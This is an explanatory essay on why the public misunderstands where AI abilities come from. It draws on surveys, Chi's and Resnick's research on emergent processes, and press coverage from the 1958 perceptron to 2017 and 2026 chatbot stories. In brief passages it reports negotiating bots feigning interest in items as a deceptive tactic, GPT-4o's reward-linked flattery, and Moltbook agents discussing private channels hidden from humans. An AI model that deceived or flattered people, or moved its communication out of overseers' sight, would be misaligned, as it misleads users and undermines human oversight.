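The answers pollsters count as correct are also incomplete. A language model does produce its reply by predicting one token after another, but "guessing" leaves out how much calculation can go into a prediction. When a model added 36 and 59, for example, Anthropic's researchers found that it used two separate paths. Someone who chooses the right answer might picture the word suggestions on a phone keyboard and conclude that a chatbot can't do sums it hasn't seen. That person would make worse predictions about what a chatbot can do than someone who chose the database.

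"People typed in answers to millions of questions" is also partly true, because developers pay people to write example answers for post-training. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts with such answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. But the statement is still a poor explanation of how AI learns to write, because OpenAI was adjusting a model that had already learned to write from other text.

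Another problem with asking people what AI can do is that the right answers change. In late 2021 AI2, a research institute in Seattle, gave 1,547 American adults a quiz of twenty statements to mark true, false or "don't know". Only 16% scored above 60%, the threshold for passing. According to *U.S. Adults Fail AI 101*, the 79% who thought AI could write basic software by itself were wrong. About a year later ChatGPT was writing short programs for the public, so most of them had been wrong only about the timing. Quizzes of this kind, including a Future of Life Institute (2025) quiz that covered matters such as whether AI can deceive people, provide little evidence of where respondents think the abilities come from.

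### Chatbots that do look things up

The belief in a database is also understandable because many AI products search the web. In an undated YouGov poll, *AI Usage poll results*, 60% of respondents said they had used AI to "look up the answer to a question", a phrase the pollsters chose. By contrast, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2025), after finding in April that 37% of adults used AI tools to research topics they were curious about, warned that products such as ChatGPT are "text generators, not search engines", although ChatGPT already had a search function by then.

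A teaching card in *Puzzled By ChatGPT?* (2026), a jigsaw puzzle for explaining AI, states that the model itself cannot look up an answer, but the product around it may open a browser and search. The answer the model would have predicted by itself may differ from the one on the web page.

Even when the product searches, the model still predicts its reply, so it can leave out a qualification or attribute a claim to the wrong page.

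Interviews show what people think better than a list of four answers can. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) reports interviews with users of Microsoft's Copilot. Participants most often thought of the model as a search engine that takes a prompt, searches the web and summarises what it finds. One explained a reply by saying that Copilot had "made its own search" and then produced a concise list. Another thought the system learned which answers were popular from other people who had asked similar questions.

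The first of these participants was nearly right, because Copilot does use results from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, to ground its replies. But web search doesn't explain everything Copilot does. If it writes a birthday poem about a particular dentist, there was no such poem on the web to find.

Many participants checked Copilot's answers with the same search engine they believed it had used. If their theory were right, this would be a weak check, because they would be consulting the same source twice. It is a better check than they had reason to think, since the model can add mistakes that are not in the search results.

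In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), a study of women seeking sexual and reproductive health information, participants often assumed that chatbots rephrase online sources or search databases. They were also unsure what companies did with their data, and some wrongly believed that companies collected only their conversations. People who think a chatbot looks up information may well tell it things they wouldn't write on a form.

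Zhang and colleagues interviewed ChatGPT users for a 2024 paper and sorted their explanations of its replies into three types. Some users saw it as a kind of magic, some as a very powerful searcher, and some as a "stochastic parrot" that puts words together by probability. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), most students blamed hallucinations on the way AI systems generate text. One wrote that they happen because language models "rely on statistical prediction", and another wrote that the responses do not come from a database. One student had looked it up before answering. These answers show that people can learn the standard explanation, though a student who repeats it may not be able to say how prediction produces a correct proof.

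Mishra worries that people who think a chatbot looks up answers in a database will trust it too much, because they assume that someone has verified the facts it retrieves. This is plausible, but the Copilot users suggest that people who think a chatbot summarises the web may trust it about as much as they trust the web. To settle the matter, researchers would have to ask the same people how they think a chatbot works and how much they trust it. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), a nationally representative survey of 2,002 adults, covers the second question by comparing trust in information from language models with trust in experts, search engines, newspapers and social media, across different subjects. The percentages for competing theories of how chatbots work all come from the United States, and British or Indian adults may not divide the same way.

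### Obedient machines and wilful ones

About 41.5% of the Americans whom Eom and colleagues surveyed agreed at least somewhat that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", while 33% disagreed and 25% neither agreed nor disagreed. Those who agreed held a view close to the popular version of Lovelace's remark. They did so even though, shortly before answering, they had read a description of generative AI as something that creates content "by learning patterns and structures from existing data".

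But the statement has at least two meanings. Some people who agree may believe that programmers specified every ability. Others may mean that a chatbot sits idle until someone types a request, which fairly described most chatbots in 2025. The percentage therefore doesn't show how many people think that abilities are programmed. Searchlight's 33% for rules written by programmers measures this more directly, at least for writing.

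The same respondents did not consistently treat AI as a passive tool. When Eom and colleagues asked whether generative AI systems should be held responsible for the consequences of their decisions, 65% agreed, though some may have been thinking of the companies behind the systems. That percentage and the percentage who agreed that the systems do only what humans tell them add up to more than 100, so at least 7% of the sample must have agreed with both statements.

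*The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) uses interviews to examine how users react when chatbots flatter them or steer them in other ways. Some participants interpreted flattering or authoritative replies as the system's own attempts to persuade them. How participants explained the replies affected whether they blamed the model, its designers or themselves. Blame is hard to assign in cases like GPT-4o's flattery, because OpenAI didn't write the flattering replies but did choose a training reward that it later thought contributed to them.

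Experience seems to affect how people explain an AI's strange behavior. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes research by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro on how people react to nonsensical replies. People who had a computer science background or used language models heavily saw the replies as errors and carried on. Novices thought the model was acting on its own, which they found uncanny, and they became more afraid of AI in general. They may not have known that a machine could produce nonsense without either breaking down or meaning it.

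How language models are presented also affects what people believe about them. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) used videos scripted to describe the models as machines, tools or companions. As the title indicates, the companion version changed which mental capacities people thought the models had. If one video can do this, some of the beliefs researchers record may be quite shallow.

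In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 21 participants go through the steps of booking a hotel with ChatGPT and with Google's Gemini, then draw where their data went. Some drew the chatbot as a representative of its parent company. This picture is sensible for questions about data, but if people applied it to abilities, it would suggest that someone at the company chose everything the chatbot can do.

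### Feeling that one understands

Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports a large difference between what people think they know about AI and how they do on a quiz. It draws on the National AI Opinion Monitor, which surveyed 5,154 American adults in July 2026. In the survey, 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works, up from 50% in late 2024. When all respondents judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, they got 48% right on average. Among daily AI users, 82% said they understood the basics, but the average score was 49%.

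The researchers recruited people through an online market research company and weighted the answers to match the population. The sample was not random, so the national percentages could be off if people who answer online surveys differ from others in ways the weights miss. This is less of a problem for the comparison between daily users and everyone else, since both groups came from the same source.

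The 48% average is harder to interpret. Random guessing would give 50%, but in the description of the survey's first wave in late 2024 by Megan Schumann, of Rutgers University's communications office, respondents could also answer "not sure", which counted as no better than a wrong answer. If the 2026 quiz kept that option, the average could come from people who knew about half the answers and chose "not sure" for the rest. If it didn't, the average person did no better than guessing. Rutgers reports the average score but not the statements in the quiz, so the figure measures general knowledge of AI, not the share of Americans who misunderstand training.

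The 2024 quiz had eight statements, three of them true, and anyone with at least five correct answers counted as having high knowledge. A person who marked every statement "inaccurate" would have got exactly five right. Among people with graduate degrees, 29% reached the high-knowledge group, compared with 20% of those without a college degree. Some of that difference could reflect suspicion of confident claims about AI rather than knowledge of how it works.

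Katherine Ognyanova, a co-author of the 2026 report, says that using AI "appears to increase confidence considerably faster than it increases knowledge". AI use may not be the cause of that confidence, since people who already feel confident about technology may be the ones who take up AI. Still, the scores of 49% and 48% give little sign that daily users know much more about AI than others.

A possible explanation is the illusion of explanatory depth, the feeling that one understands how something works in more detail than one does. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described it in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002). They asked students at Yale to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets and helicopters. The students then wrote step-by-step explanations of some of the devices and rated their understanding again. Their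 ratings fell, and fell further after a question that tested the explanation, such as how a helicopter changes from hovering to flying forwards.

Ordinary overconfidence doesn't fully explain this, because ratings fell less when Rozenblit and Keil asked about facts, such as the capitals of countries. They fell little or not at all for procedures like baking biscuits or for the plots of films. People can easily check whether they know a capital, but they seldom have to explain how a toilet works.

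People were most overconfident about devices with many visible parts, apparently because they confused being able to see how the parts fit together with already knowing it. That explanation fits chatbots badly, since their working parts are all hidden. Another of their suggestions, that people mistake knowing what a thing does for knowing how it does it, fits much better. Most of Searchlight's respondents knew that chatbots answer questions in text, and using one daily would make that knowledge feel very secure.

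*Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024), which covers 282 people in six countries, hints at the same effect. When asked essentially whether they could explain AI to an expert, 60% said they had heard of the term but didn't feel confident explaining it. They seem much less confident than the public in the survey where 59% said they understood the basics. The sample was small and two years older, so the comparison proves little, but the thought of having to explain something to an expert might well lower people's confidence before they start writing.

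The Rutgers figures don't show that daily users overestimate how well they understand AI. The 82% is a share of people and the 49% is a share of statements, so the gap between them doesn't measure overconfidence. Some daily users may also have taken "the basics of how AI works" to mean how to get a good summary out of it, which they may know well. A proper test would follow Rozenblit and Keil by asking daily users to rate their understanding, explain step by step how a chatbot came to be able to translate French, and then rate their understanding again.

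If their ratings fell, that would explain why people don't notice the gaps in their theories, but not why they fill them by assuming that AI has databases and written rules, or sometimes a will. Chi's work on how people learn about processes that no single part controls offers one explanation for this preference.

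## Why are processes without a designer or controller hard to understand?

Biology courses often cover both how blood circulates through the body and how a drop of dye spreads through water, and pupils start out with wrong ideas about each. After reading a textbook, most correct their ideas about blood but keep their wrong ideas about dye. Chi (2005) argues in *Commonsense Conceptions of Emergent Processes* that the two processes have different causal structures, and that people tend to assume everything works the way blood circulation does.

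### Blood and dye

The heart pumps blood around two loops. Its right side sends blood to the lungs to pick up oxygen, and its left side sends that blood to the rest of the body. Someone can explain the direction of the flow by pointing to the valves and the way the vessels connect, and its speed by pointing to the heart. Chi calls this a direct process because particular parts with their own jobs produce the overall pattern.

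Chi describes two beakers joined by a tube, one holding dark blue water and the other clear water. The dye and water molecules all move at random and bump into each other, and none of them is heading for the clear water. Yet the blue seems to flow into the clear beaker until both are the same shade.

Some invented numbers show how this can produce a flow. Suppose the left beaker starts with 1,000 dye molecules and the right with none, and each molecule has a one-in-ten chance of crossing to the other side in any minute. In the first minute, about 100 cross to the right and none come back. In the second, about 90 of the remaining 900 cross to the right and 10 come back, a net flow of 80. In the third, the net flow is 64. The net flow keeps shrinking until each beaker holds about 500 molecules. The colour then stops changing, although about 50 molecules still cross each way every minute. Every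 molecule was equally likely to cross whichever side it was on, so the net flow to the right came only from there being more molecules on the left.

Chi calls this an emergent process and lists ten attributes that separate it from a direct one:

| | Circulation (direct) | Dye in water (emergent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Behaviour | Valves open and close; chambers squeeze | All molecules move and collide |
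| 2. Partners | Each part interacts only with certain others | Any molecule can hit any other |
| 3. Timing | The upper chamber contracts before the lower one | Collisions happen everywhere at once |
| 4. Dependence | The lower chamber has to wait for the upper one | Each collision is independent of those elsewhere |
| 5. Ending | When blood stops flowing, the heart has stopped too | Molecules keep moving after the colour evens out |
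| 6. Who produces the pattern | Subgroups: the lungs belong to only one loop | All the molecules together |
| 7. Effect of one part | A hole in the heart's inner wall reduces the oxygen delivered | The flow continues if someone removes some molecules |
| 8. Match with the pattern | Blood flows the way the valves open | A molecule can move against the flow |
| 9. Importance | A weak chamber does more harm than a leaky valve | No collision matters more than another |
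| 10. Purpose | Valves help to deliver oxygen | Collisions have no overall purpose |

A process can belong to one kind without having all ten of its attributes.

### Why some mistakes survive teaching

In a 1994 study by Chi and three colleagues, 24 eighth-graders read a 101-sentence passage about circulation. Half started with what Chi calls a "single loop" model, in which the heart sends blood to the body, takes it back and replenishes its oxygen. After about two hours of study, only one pupil still had this model, and 71% had the correct one with two loops. Pupils in two classroom studies did far worse with diffusion, the process that spreads dye through water. About 3 of 100 tenth-graders in one study, and 1 of 252 eighth-graders in the other, reached what the researchers called "sound understanding".

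Chi's explanation is that the pupils had put circulation in the right basic category and diffusion in the wrong one. She breaks the single-loop model into five statements, such as "blood flows from the heart to the body in arteries". The only false one is that blood gets its oxygen in the heart. A teacher can correct it by saying that this happens in the lungs, and the pupil can keep most of the rest.

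A pupil's explanation of how gases cross the walls of the lungs was much harder to correct. The pupil said that oxygen comes in "and then" carbon dioxide goes out, because the carbon dioxide "wants to get out into a lower concentration". Chi finds several attributes of a direct process in this explanation: the gases take turns, form two separate groups, travel in fixed directions and have a purpose. If a teacher corrects only the idea that molecules want things, the pupil can still imagine two groups of molecules swapping places.

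Chi thinks this pupil would have to move diffusion into another category to understand it. The pupil may not realise this, and may not have a category of emergent processes to move it into. This is how Chi explains why some misconceptions are robust, meaning that they survive ordinary teaching.

Chi argues that bad textbooks and invisible molecules don't fully explain why pupils find diffusion hard to understand. Textbooks do explain it badly, for instance by saying that molecules move from high concentration to low, which suggests that they all go one way. But the circulation passage also left important ideas unstated, and most pupils worked them out, even though they can't see their own hearts any more than they can see molecules.

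Chi's evidence that diffusion is harder to understand than circulation is weaker than it appears from the scores. The circulation pupils took part in a laboratory study, while the diffusion pupils learned in ordinary classrooms, and the researchers scored the two topics differently. In the circulation study, pupils answered only about 48% of the hardest questions correctly, so a stricter standard might have made that topic look difficult too. In 2005, Chi called her account "speculative" and said she had not yet tested it systematically.

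She also suggests that the preference for direct causes may be innate, because even infants seem to understand them. Other explanations are cultural. *Addressing robust misconceptions through the ontological distinction between sequential and emergent processes* (2017) traces the preference to familiarity with stories and everyday routines, in which one event follows another. Resnick (1994), in *Learning About Life*, points to Newton's image of the universe as clockwork, in which one gear turns the next. These suggestions are compatible, but none explains why diffusion in particular should be harder than other topics unless something like Chi's two categories is also correct.

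### Leaders, seeds and traffic jams

Mitchel Resnick, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described a similar habit nine years before Chi's paper. In *Beyond the Centralized Mindset*, he argues that when people see a pattern, they generally assume someone or something is in charge of it. For example, they think the bird at the front of a flock is leading the others. According to newer theories of flocking, each bird reacts to the birds near it, and the one in front just happens to be there.

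Resnick built a programming language called StarLogo, which lets students write rules for thousands of simple "creatures" and watch what they do together. Two high-school students, whom he calls Ari and Fadhil, used it to simulate cars on a one-lane road. Each car slowed down if another was close ahead and otherwise sped up to the speed limit. The students also included a police radar trap. A jam formed behind it, as they expected, and they then removed the trap.

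A jam formed anyway because the cars had started at random positions, so some were closer together than others and had to brake. Other students Resnick asked had also predicted that the cars would end up evenly spaced. One of them, Frank, said, "I didn't think there would be any problem, since there was nothing there." The students thought a jam needed what Resnick calls a "seed", such as an accident or a broken bridge.

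The jam also drifted backwards while every car in it drove forwards. Uri Wilensky and Resnick use this in *Thinking in Levels* (1999) to describe another mistake, which they call a confusion of levels. The students thought of the jam as a collection of cars, so they expected it to move as the cars did. But cars keep leaving the front of a jam while others join at the back, so the bunched-up stretch moves backwards. Levy and Wilensky say that in an important sense a traffic jam is a wave in the density of cars and isn't made of cars.

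Wilensky and Resnick think the word "level" adds to the confusion because it has several meanings. In an army, a general is a level above a sergeant and gives orders. A year is a level above a month because it contains months. A traffic jam contains cars as a year contains months, but its behaviour comes from how the cars interact, and it gives them no orders. Even experts can confuse these meanings. When Wilensky and Resnick showed the traffic program to two visiting computer scientists, one suggested that Los Angeles has so many accidents because the cars rush forwards while the jams move backwards. The other objected that cars crash into cars, not into jams, and it took them half an hour to sort this out.

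The centralized mindset that Resnick describes is a mistake about control, and it involves several of Chi's attributes. A leader bird would be a single part with special importance, a direct effect on the flock and a purpose. The confusion of levels is mostly about her eighth attribute, whether the parts behave like the pattern. Someone could make this second mistake without the first, for example by knowing that nobody is directing the traffic but still being surprised when the jam moves backwards.

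### Seeing purpose in nature

Resnick thought that the centralized mindset also explains much of the resistance to the theory of evolution, since many people insist that someone must have designed living things. The psychologist Deborah Kelemen has studied a more general tendency to explain natural things by what they are for. In a 1999 study, she asked American schoolchildren why some rocks were pointy. They tended to prefer answers like "so that animals could scratch on them" to the physical explanation that bits of material had piled up over time.

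Adults know better about rocks, but they don't seem to completely lose the tendency to explain nature by purpose. Kelemen and Evelyn Rosset (2009) asked university students to judge statements such as "the sun makes light so that plants can photosynthesize". Students who had to answer within a few seconds accepted more false statements. In 2013, Kelemen and other colleagues found the same effect in professional physical scientists. So the wrong explanation can still come to mind more easily even after people learn the right one.

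The psychologist Andrew Shtulman found a related mistake about evolution that people can make without believing in a designer. In a 2006 study, he asked people to show how a population of moths might become darker over many generations. Some showed every moth getting a little darker with each generation. In Darwin's theory, individual moths don't change colour. The population contains both light and dark moths, and its average colour darkens because more of the dark ones survive to breed.

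Moths, jams and dye all have this structure, but a preference for explanations based on purpose differs from a preference for explanations based on direct causes. For example, people could believe that dye molecules take turns without thinking that the molecules want anything. AI also differs from Kelemen's rocks, which nobody made for a purpose, because people do make machines for purposes, and asking what a machine is for is usually a good way to find out how it works.

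### Chi's revision: wolves and ants

Chi (2023), in *Individualistic and collective causal knowledge structures for understanding sequential and emergent processes*, reorganises her ten attributes into a framework called PAIR-C, which stands for the pattern, agents, interactions, relations among those interactions, and causal mechanism that links the agents to the pattern. She now calls direct processes "sequential". People understand these through individualistic thinking, in which they look for one responsible agent or group. To understand emergent processes, they need collective thinking, in which they consider all the interactions together.

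Her main examples are wolves chasing prey and ants collecting food, both of which can form a line. In her account, one wolf starts the chase and others join behind it, so the short line at the start remains part of the longer one. The strongest wolves corner the prey, and the alpha wolf kills it. The ants begin scattered. Each one lays down a chemical trail and follows the trails it detects, and over about 45 minutes most of them converge on one route. The queen doesn't take part, though students often say that she tells the ants where to go.

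The most important addition is the causal mechanism. Chi says that each step in a sequential process adds something to the pattern, as when someone threads beads on a string. She calls this cumulative summing. In an emergent process, the pattern at each moment is the net result of what all the agents are doing at that moment, which she calls collective summing. For the ants, one could calculate their average distance from the final route at each moment and watch it shrink.

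The distinction is less clear than Chi suggests. She says the net sum at one moment is unrelated to the net sum at the next, and gives the example of a stock market that rises for five days. But each day's index starts roughly where the last one ended, and dye spreads from wherever it has already reached. Wolves may not be a good example of a controlled process either. In 2011, Cristina Muro and colleagues simulated wolves that followed two simple rules, one for approaching the prey and one for keeping away from other wolves. The simulated wolves surrounded the prey without a leader or any communication. This doesn't prove that real wolves hunt this way, but it means people can't classify a process just by noticing what looks like a leader.

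Chi also built the framework in a somewhat circular way. She assumed that the features students used when they wrongly explained emergent processes were features of sequential thinking. She then looked for their opposites and checked them against scientific explanations, using several dozen pairs of processes. So the match between students' mistakes and PAIR-C's description of sequential thinking isn't independent evidence for PAIR-C. A better test is whether teaching people the general structure helps them with topics they haven't studied.

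### The fragments objection

Andrea diSessa, who studies how people learn physics, doubts that wrong explanations come from one underlying theory. He thinks intuitive physics consists of many small pieces, each generalized from everyday experience. One is that a thing keeps moving only while something pushes it, which is a reasonable conclusion to draw from moving furniture. Different questions bring different pieces to mind. A student whom Chi quotes said that the particles of ink were "crowded" and wanted to "even out". On diSessa's view, the student could just be applying what they know about crowds to ink.

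This would also explain why students change their answers so readily. Chi describes them as both confident and fickle, cheerfully offering another explanation when an interviewer challenges a wrong one. She replies that they are drawing on different features of the same individualistic structure. There are 1,023 ways to choose one or more of ten attributes, so a single structure could produce many different answers. But a theory that accounts equally well for consistent and inconsistent answers is hard to test using students' answers alone. In 2005 Chi accepted that there wasn't enough evidence to choose between the two views and that both could be right at different levels of explanation.

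Ayush Gupta, David Hammer and Edward Redish made the more specific objection in 2010 that experts and novices move between basic categories quite flexibly, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a learner gets stuck in one. A physicist may talk about heat "flowing" out of a cup, as if it were a liquid, and a minute later explain it as the motion of molecules.

James Slotta, who had worked with Chi, defended her theory in 2011, and Chi continued the defence in a 2023 paper. She says that people can move between categories if they have both. A child who thinks a whale is a fish can easily accept that it is a mammal because they already know about mammals. Students struggle to understand diffusion because they have no collective structure to move to, or don't realise that they need one. Experts have both structures and need both, since many processes are sequential.

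That answers the point about physicists, but it makes the theory depend heavily on novices lacking the second structure, and they may not lack it. In a 2017 study, Tina Grotzer and colleagues interviewed fourth- and sixth-graders and found some form of decentralized or emergent reasoning in 73% of instances before any lessons. When asked why children might be sitting evenly spaced on a rug, one pupil said that the teacher could have assigned the places or that each child could have chosen one. The sample was small, and seating on a rug is easier to understand than the behaviour of molecules. Still, this pupil evidently had the idea of a pattern that nobody arranged. Many learners may just need help recognising when to use that idea.

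### Does AI training fit either category?

Chi developed her categories for school science, so applying them to AI is an extension her experiments did not test. Her 2023 paper offers a useful first step, which is to specify the pattern and the agents. For a language model, the agents could be the weights, and the pattern could be the model's growing ability to translate French during pretraining.

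Training looks emergent on the first attribute. The training program changes every weight by the same rule, whether the weight is used for French or arithmetic, just as all the molecules collide in the same way.

Training is closer to a direct process on the second attribute. Any molecule can bump into any other, but the architecture fixes which weights feed into which calculations, and in what order.

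The third attribute, timing, is mixed. The program changes all the weights at once, but each update starts from the values that the last one left. Training therefore involves both of PAIR-C's kinds of summing. For a large model, the program combines slopes from many pieces of text to calculate an update (collective summing), then adds that update to the existing weights (cumulative summing).

The fourth attribute is independence, and weights are far from independent. In a tiny model that multiplies its input by a weight *a* and then by a weight *b*, the slope for *a* is proportional to *b*, so the program leaves *a* unchanged when *b* is zero. In a large model, the right adjustment to one weight can depend on an enormous number of others. This dependence resembles a direct process on Chi's list, but it makes training harder to follow.

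On the fifth point, the weights stop changing when developers stop the program, just as blood stops flowing when a heart stops. If developers left the program running after the model had more or less stopped improving, the weights would usually keep shifting a little with each new batch of text, more like dye molecules that keep moving after the colour is even.

The next two attributes concern who produces the pattern and how much one part can affect it. At the start, no group of weights is dedicated to translation. After training, researchers can find groups that contribute to particular tasks, such as the features for Dallas and Texas in Anthropic's work. Changing one weight usually makes no noticeable difference, as with one molecule of dye. The exceptions also bear on the ninth attribute, equal importance. Mengxia Yu and colleagues reported in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*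 (2024) that removing a single weight could destroy a model's ability to produce sensible text, a much larger effect than any one molecule of dye has.

The two remaining attributes, purpose and match with the pattern, depend on which pattern someone is asking about. If the pattern is the falling loss, training is close to a direct process, because the objective is explicit and one central rule controls every update. By contrast, a molecule's movements have no such connection to the colour of the water.

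If the pattern is the ability to translate French, the changes to individual weights mostly don't match it. The update rule contains nothing about French. One weight might rise for a thousand updates and then fall again while the translations steadily improve, and no instruction assigns the skill to any particular weight. The ability can still have a purpose, since the developers may have added French text to produce it.

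Training has attributes from both of Chi's categories, which is a problem for the strictest version of her theory. In her 2023 paper, she says that once a process belongs to one category, no feature of the other applies. The falling loss and the growing ability are the same changes to the same weights, so it is hard to rescue this claim by treating them as two processes. It seems better to ask about each of her attributes separately than to decide which kind of process training is.

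Resnick's account of StarLogo comes closer to what AI developers do. He writes of its users, "You are acting as a designer, but the resulting patterns are not designed." Ari and Fadhil wrote the rules for the cars and got a traffic jam they hadn't planned. The main difference is that StarLogo didn't adjust the cars' rules based on the resulting traffic, whereas a training program adjusts the weights based on the loss.

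### Which mistake are people making about AI?

The belief that programmers wrote rules for each ability fits the centralized mindset well because it treats the programmer as a leader, like the bird people assume leads a flock. The belief that the machine willed its own ability also assumes a leader, but one inside the computer. Someone who learns that no programmer wrote the rules might therefore switch from the first belief to the second, much as Chi's students replaced one wrong explanation with another.

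The comparison of a chatbot to a database fits Chi's theory less well. A database has no leader, and the main mistake in the comparison is to treat an ability as a stock of finished answers. This is closer to a mistake described in an earlier version of the theory, in which students think of a process as a substance or a thing. For example, they imagine that a hot metal bar contains "hotness", when its heat is the motion of its atoms. A person who thinks that a chatbot contains answers is similarly treating a calculation as a thing.

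People can also confuse levels of description. Wilensky and Resnick point out that a computer program has several correct descriptions, from the movement of electrons up to algorithms and "intentions". Someone who reasons that a model trained to predict words can only do trivial things with words makes the same mistake as the student who thought a traffic jam must move forwards because its cars do. The opposite mistake is to see a model write a deceptive message and conclude that the training program is deceptive.

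A further complication is that producing a reply is a different process from learning to produce one. A reply grows token by token, like Chi's string of beads. The model adds each token to the end of the text and leaves the earlier ones in place. But a great many weights contribute to the choice of each token. Chi warns that explaining an emergent process by a subgroup of its parts is as mistaken as explaining it by one leader, and she criticises Levy and Wilensky for treating subgroup explanations as a step towards understanding. Levy and Wilensky's approach seems more useful for a trained model, since researchers have traced groups of weights that explain some of its answers.

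A much simpler explanation for some of the public's mistakes is that people generalise from other software. A payroll program does follow rules that someone wrote, and a library catalogue does look up its answers. Unlike the idea that a dye wants to go somewhere, these mistakes have a basis in experience, because most people have used hundreds of programs that work the way they think a chatbot does. If this is the whole explanation, a clear account of training might correct the mistakes, much as a textbook passage corrected most pupils' ideas about blood. But if Chi is right, people will fit that account into their old picture, perhaps by imagining that training means storing the answers.

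Researchers could compare the two explanations by asking the same people about ants, dye and chatbots. If people lack a general idea of collective causes, those who think the queen directs the ants should be more likely to think that a programmer specified each of a chatbot's abilities, even among people with similar education. If people are reasoning from ordinary software, their beliefs about ants should matter much less than which programs they are used to.

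## How does the press explain abilities that nobody programmed?

Most people will never train a model, so they get some of their ideas about the source of AI's abilities from the news. Some reporters leave out training and mistakenly write as if programmers had specified an ability or the machine had taught itself from nothing.

The idea of a machine teaching itself makes better headlines, and it appears in most of the famous cases. But it often depends on the other mistake, which is to think that someone programmed the machine's behaviour. A reporter who writes that a machine has defied its programming, for example, assumes that someone programmed the behaviour it departed from.

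### The perceptron, 1958

In July 1958 the US Navy showed reporters the perceptron, a design for a learning machine by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. According to the New York Times report, quoted in The Conversation, the Navy expected a machine that could walk, talk, "reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* mentions another piece the newspaper ran a few days later, headlined "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself".

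The machine did not exist yet. That summer, Rosenblatt (1958) wrote that he expected a working model within a year. His results so far came from mathematics and from simulations on an IBM computer. The Navy's demonstration was one of these simulations, and after about fifty trials it could tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right.

The design has light sensors that connect at random to a few hundred units. Some units count towards one answer and the rest towards the other, such as "square" and "circle". The group that sends the stronger total signal decides the answer. A unit gains strength whenever it is active, and units in the winning group gain it faster. To train the perceptron, an experimenter shows it squares and circles and forces the right answer each time. Rosenblatt calculated that a version with 100 units in each group, after training on 100 squares and 100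 circles, would be right about 92% of the time on those shapes and 85% on new ones.

Rosenblatt found that without an experimenter, this perceptron drifted towards giving the same answer to everything. He had proved that a modified version, in which the units' strength faded over time, would sort shapes into meaningful groups without help, and he had started to simulate it. The claim about a machine that taught itself therefore rested mostly on that proof.

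*Smithsonian magazine* describes footage from the mid-1960s in which a researcher shows slides of faces to the finished machine. When it classifies George Harrison of the Beatles as a woman, the researcher flips a switch to signal the error.

The newspaper's exaggeration came at least partly from Rosenblatt himself. He opens his article by promising a machine that would recognise its surroundings "without any human training or control". Popular Science's *From the archives* quotes him as saying that it would be possible to build brains that were conscious of their existence. Open Book Collective, introducing a recent biography, says that Rosenblatt, his financial backers and the press all oversold the perceptron. The biography, Dobson and Mosteirin's *Perceptron* (2025), says that an early history of AI quoted a scientist who called Rosenblatt a "press agent's dream".

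But Rosenblatt also told his readers not to expect practical applications soon. He explained that the perceptron did not recognise a shape by matching it against stored images. Many people still mistakenly think that chatbots work by matching what they are given against a stored collection.

Writers who try to correct the hype can make mistakes too. The Conversation uses the 1958 report as a warning about today's claims, but it also states that language models improve as they interact with users. In fact, a released model's weights don't change during a conversation.

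### Facebook's negotiating bots, 2017

In 2017, researchers at Facebook and Georgia Tech trained chatbots to bargain with each other over books, hats and balls. They first taught the bots to imitate several thousand negotiations between people, then rewarded them for getting good deals. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) explains that the bots had no incentive to stick to English. They drifted into lines such as "i i can i i i everything else", which meant roughly "I'll have three, and you have everything else."

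The Telegraph reported that Facebook had shut down robots after they invented a language. The Logical Indian's *Did Facebook Shut Down A "Creepy AI" For Inventing Its Own Language?* (2017) collected other headlines, including one in which engineers "panic, pull plug". Gadgets 360's *Facebook Shuts Down AI System After Bots Create Language Humans Can't Understand* said the bots had started speaking their own language, "defying codes provided".

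That last phrase combines both mistakes by assuming that someone wrote code telling the bots to speak English and that the bots then chose to disobey. But the bots spoke English at first because they had learned from English conversations. Once the researchers rewarded only the deals, training did not penalize changes in wording that didn't hurt the deals.

Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, wrote in a post that Netimperative quotes that agents trying to solve a task "will often find unintuitive ways to maximize reward", and that changing the parameters of an experiment is not the same as shutting down AI. According to Kahn, the researchers changed the set-up because they wanted bots that could negotiate with people. Their paper, *Deal or No Deal?*, had described the change in June, about six weeks before the panic. They held one bot's weights fixed while the other learned, which kept the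 conversation closer to English.

Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook "shutting" its AI* (2017) criticises the coverage for not explaining that the bots were part of a research project and that bots had invented languages before. It also notes that Facebook issued no statement to stop the story, so most of the rebuttal came from Batra's post, in which he called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible".

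The paper contained a better example of an ability that nobody programmed. Some bots learned to feign interest in an item that was worth nothing to them, so they could later give it up in exchange for something that was worth more to them. The researchers didn't program this tactic, but they chose a reward that favored it.

Kahn compares the 2017 stories with the coverage of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that launched in January 2026. Some reports claimed that agents there were "spontaneously" discussing private channels that humans couldn't see. Kahn thinks the agents were probably reproducing patterns in their training data, which contains a lot of science fiction and many Reddit posts by people asking to talk in private. Batra suspects that the data also contained coverage of his experiment.

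Some of the agents may not have chosen the topic. A researcher looked into three viral screenshots of these discussions and linked two to human accounts that were marketing AI messaging apps. The third showed a post that did not exist.

Kahn's explanation probably understates the role of rewards. He writes that language models get only a tiny part of their training from reinforcement learning, the method behind the Facebook bots' drift, but developers now use it heavily to train models for coding and other long tasks. His better-supported point is that the agents' weights were fixed, so they were not learning a secret language from each other as the Facebook bots had.

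### Google and Bengali, 2023

On 16 April 2023 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* said that some AI systems were teaching themselves skills that nobody expected them to have. Its example was a Google model that had adapted "on its own" to Bengali, which the presenter, Scott Pelley, said it was not trained to know. James Manyika, a Google executive, told him that the model could translate all of Bengali after very little prompting in the language.

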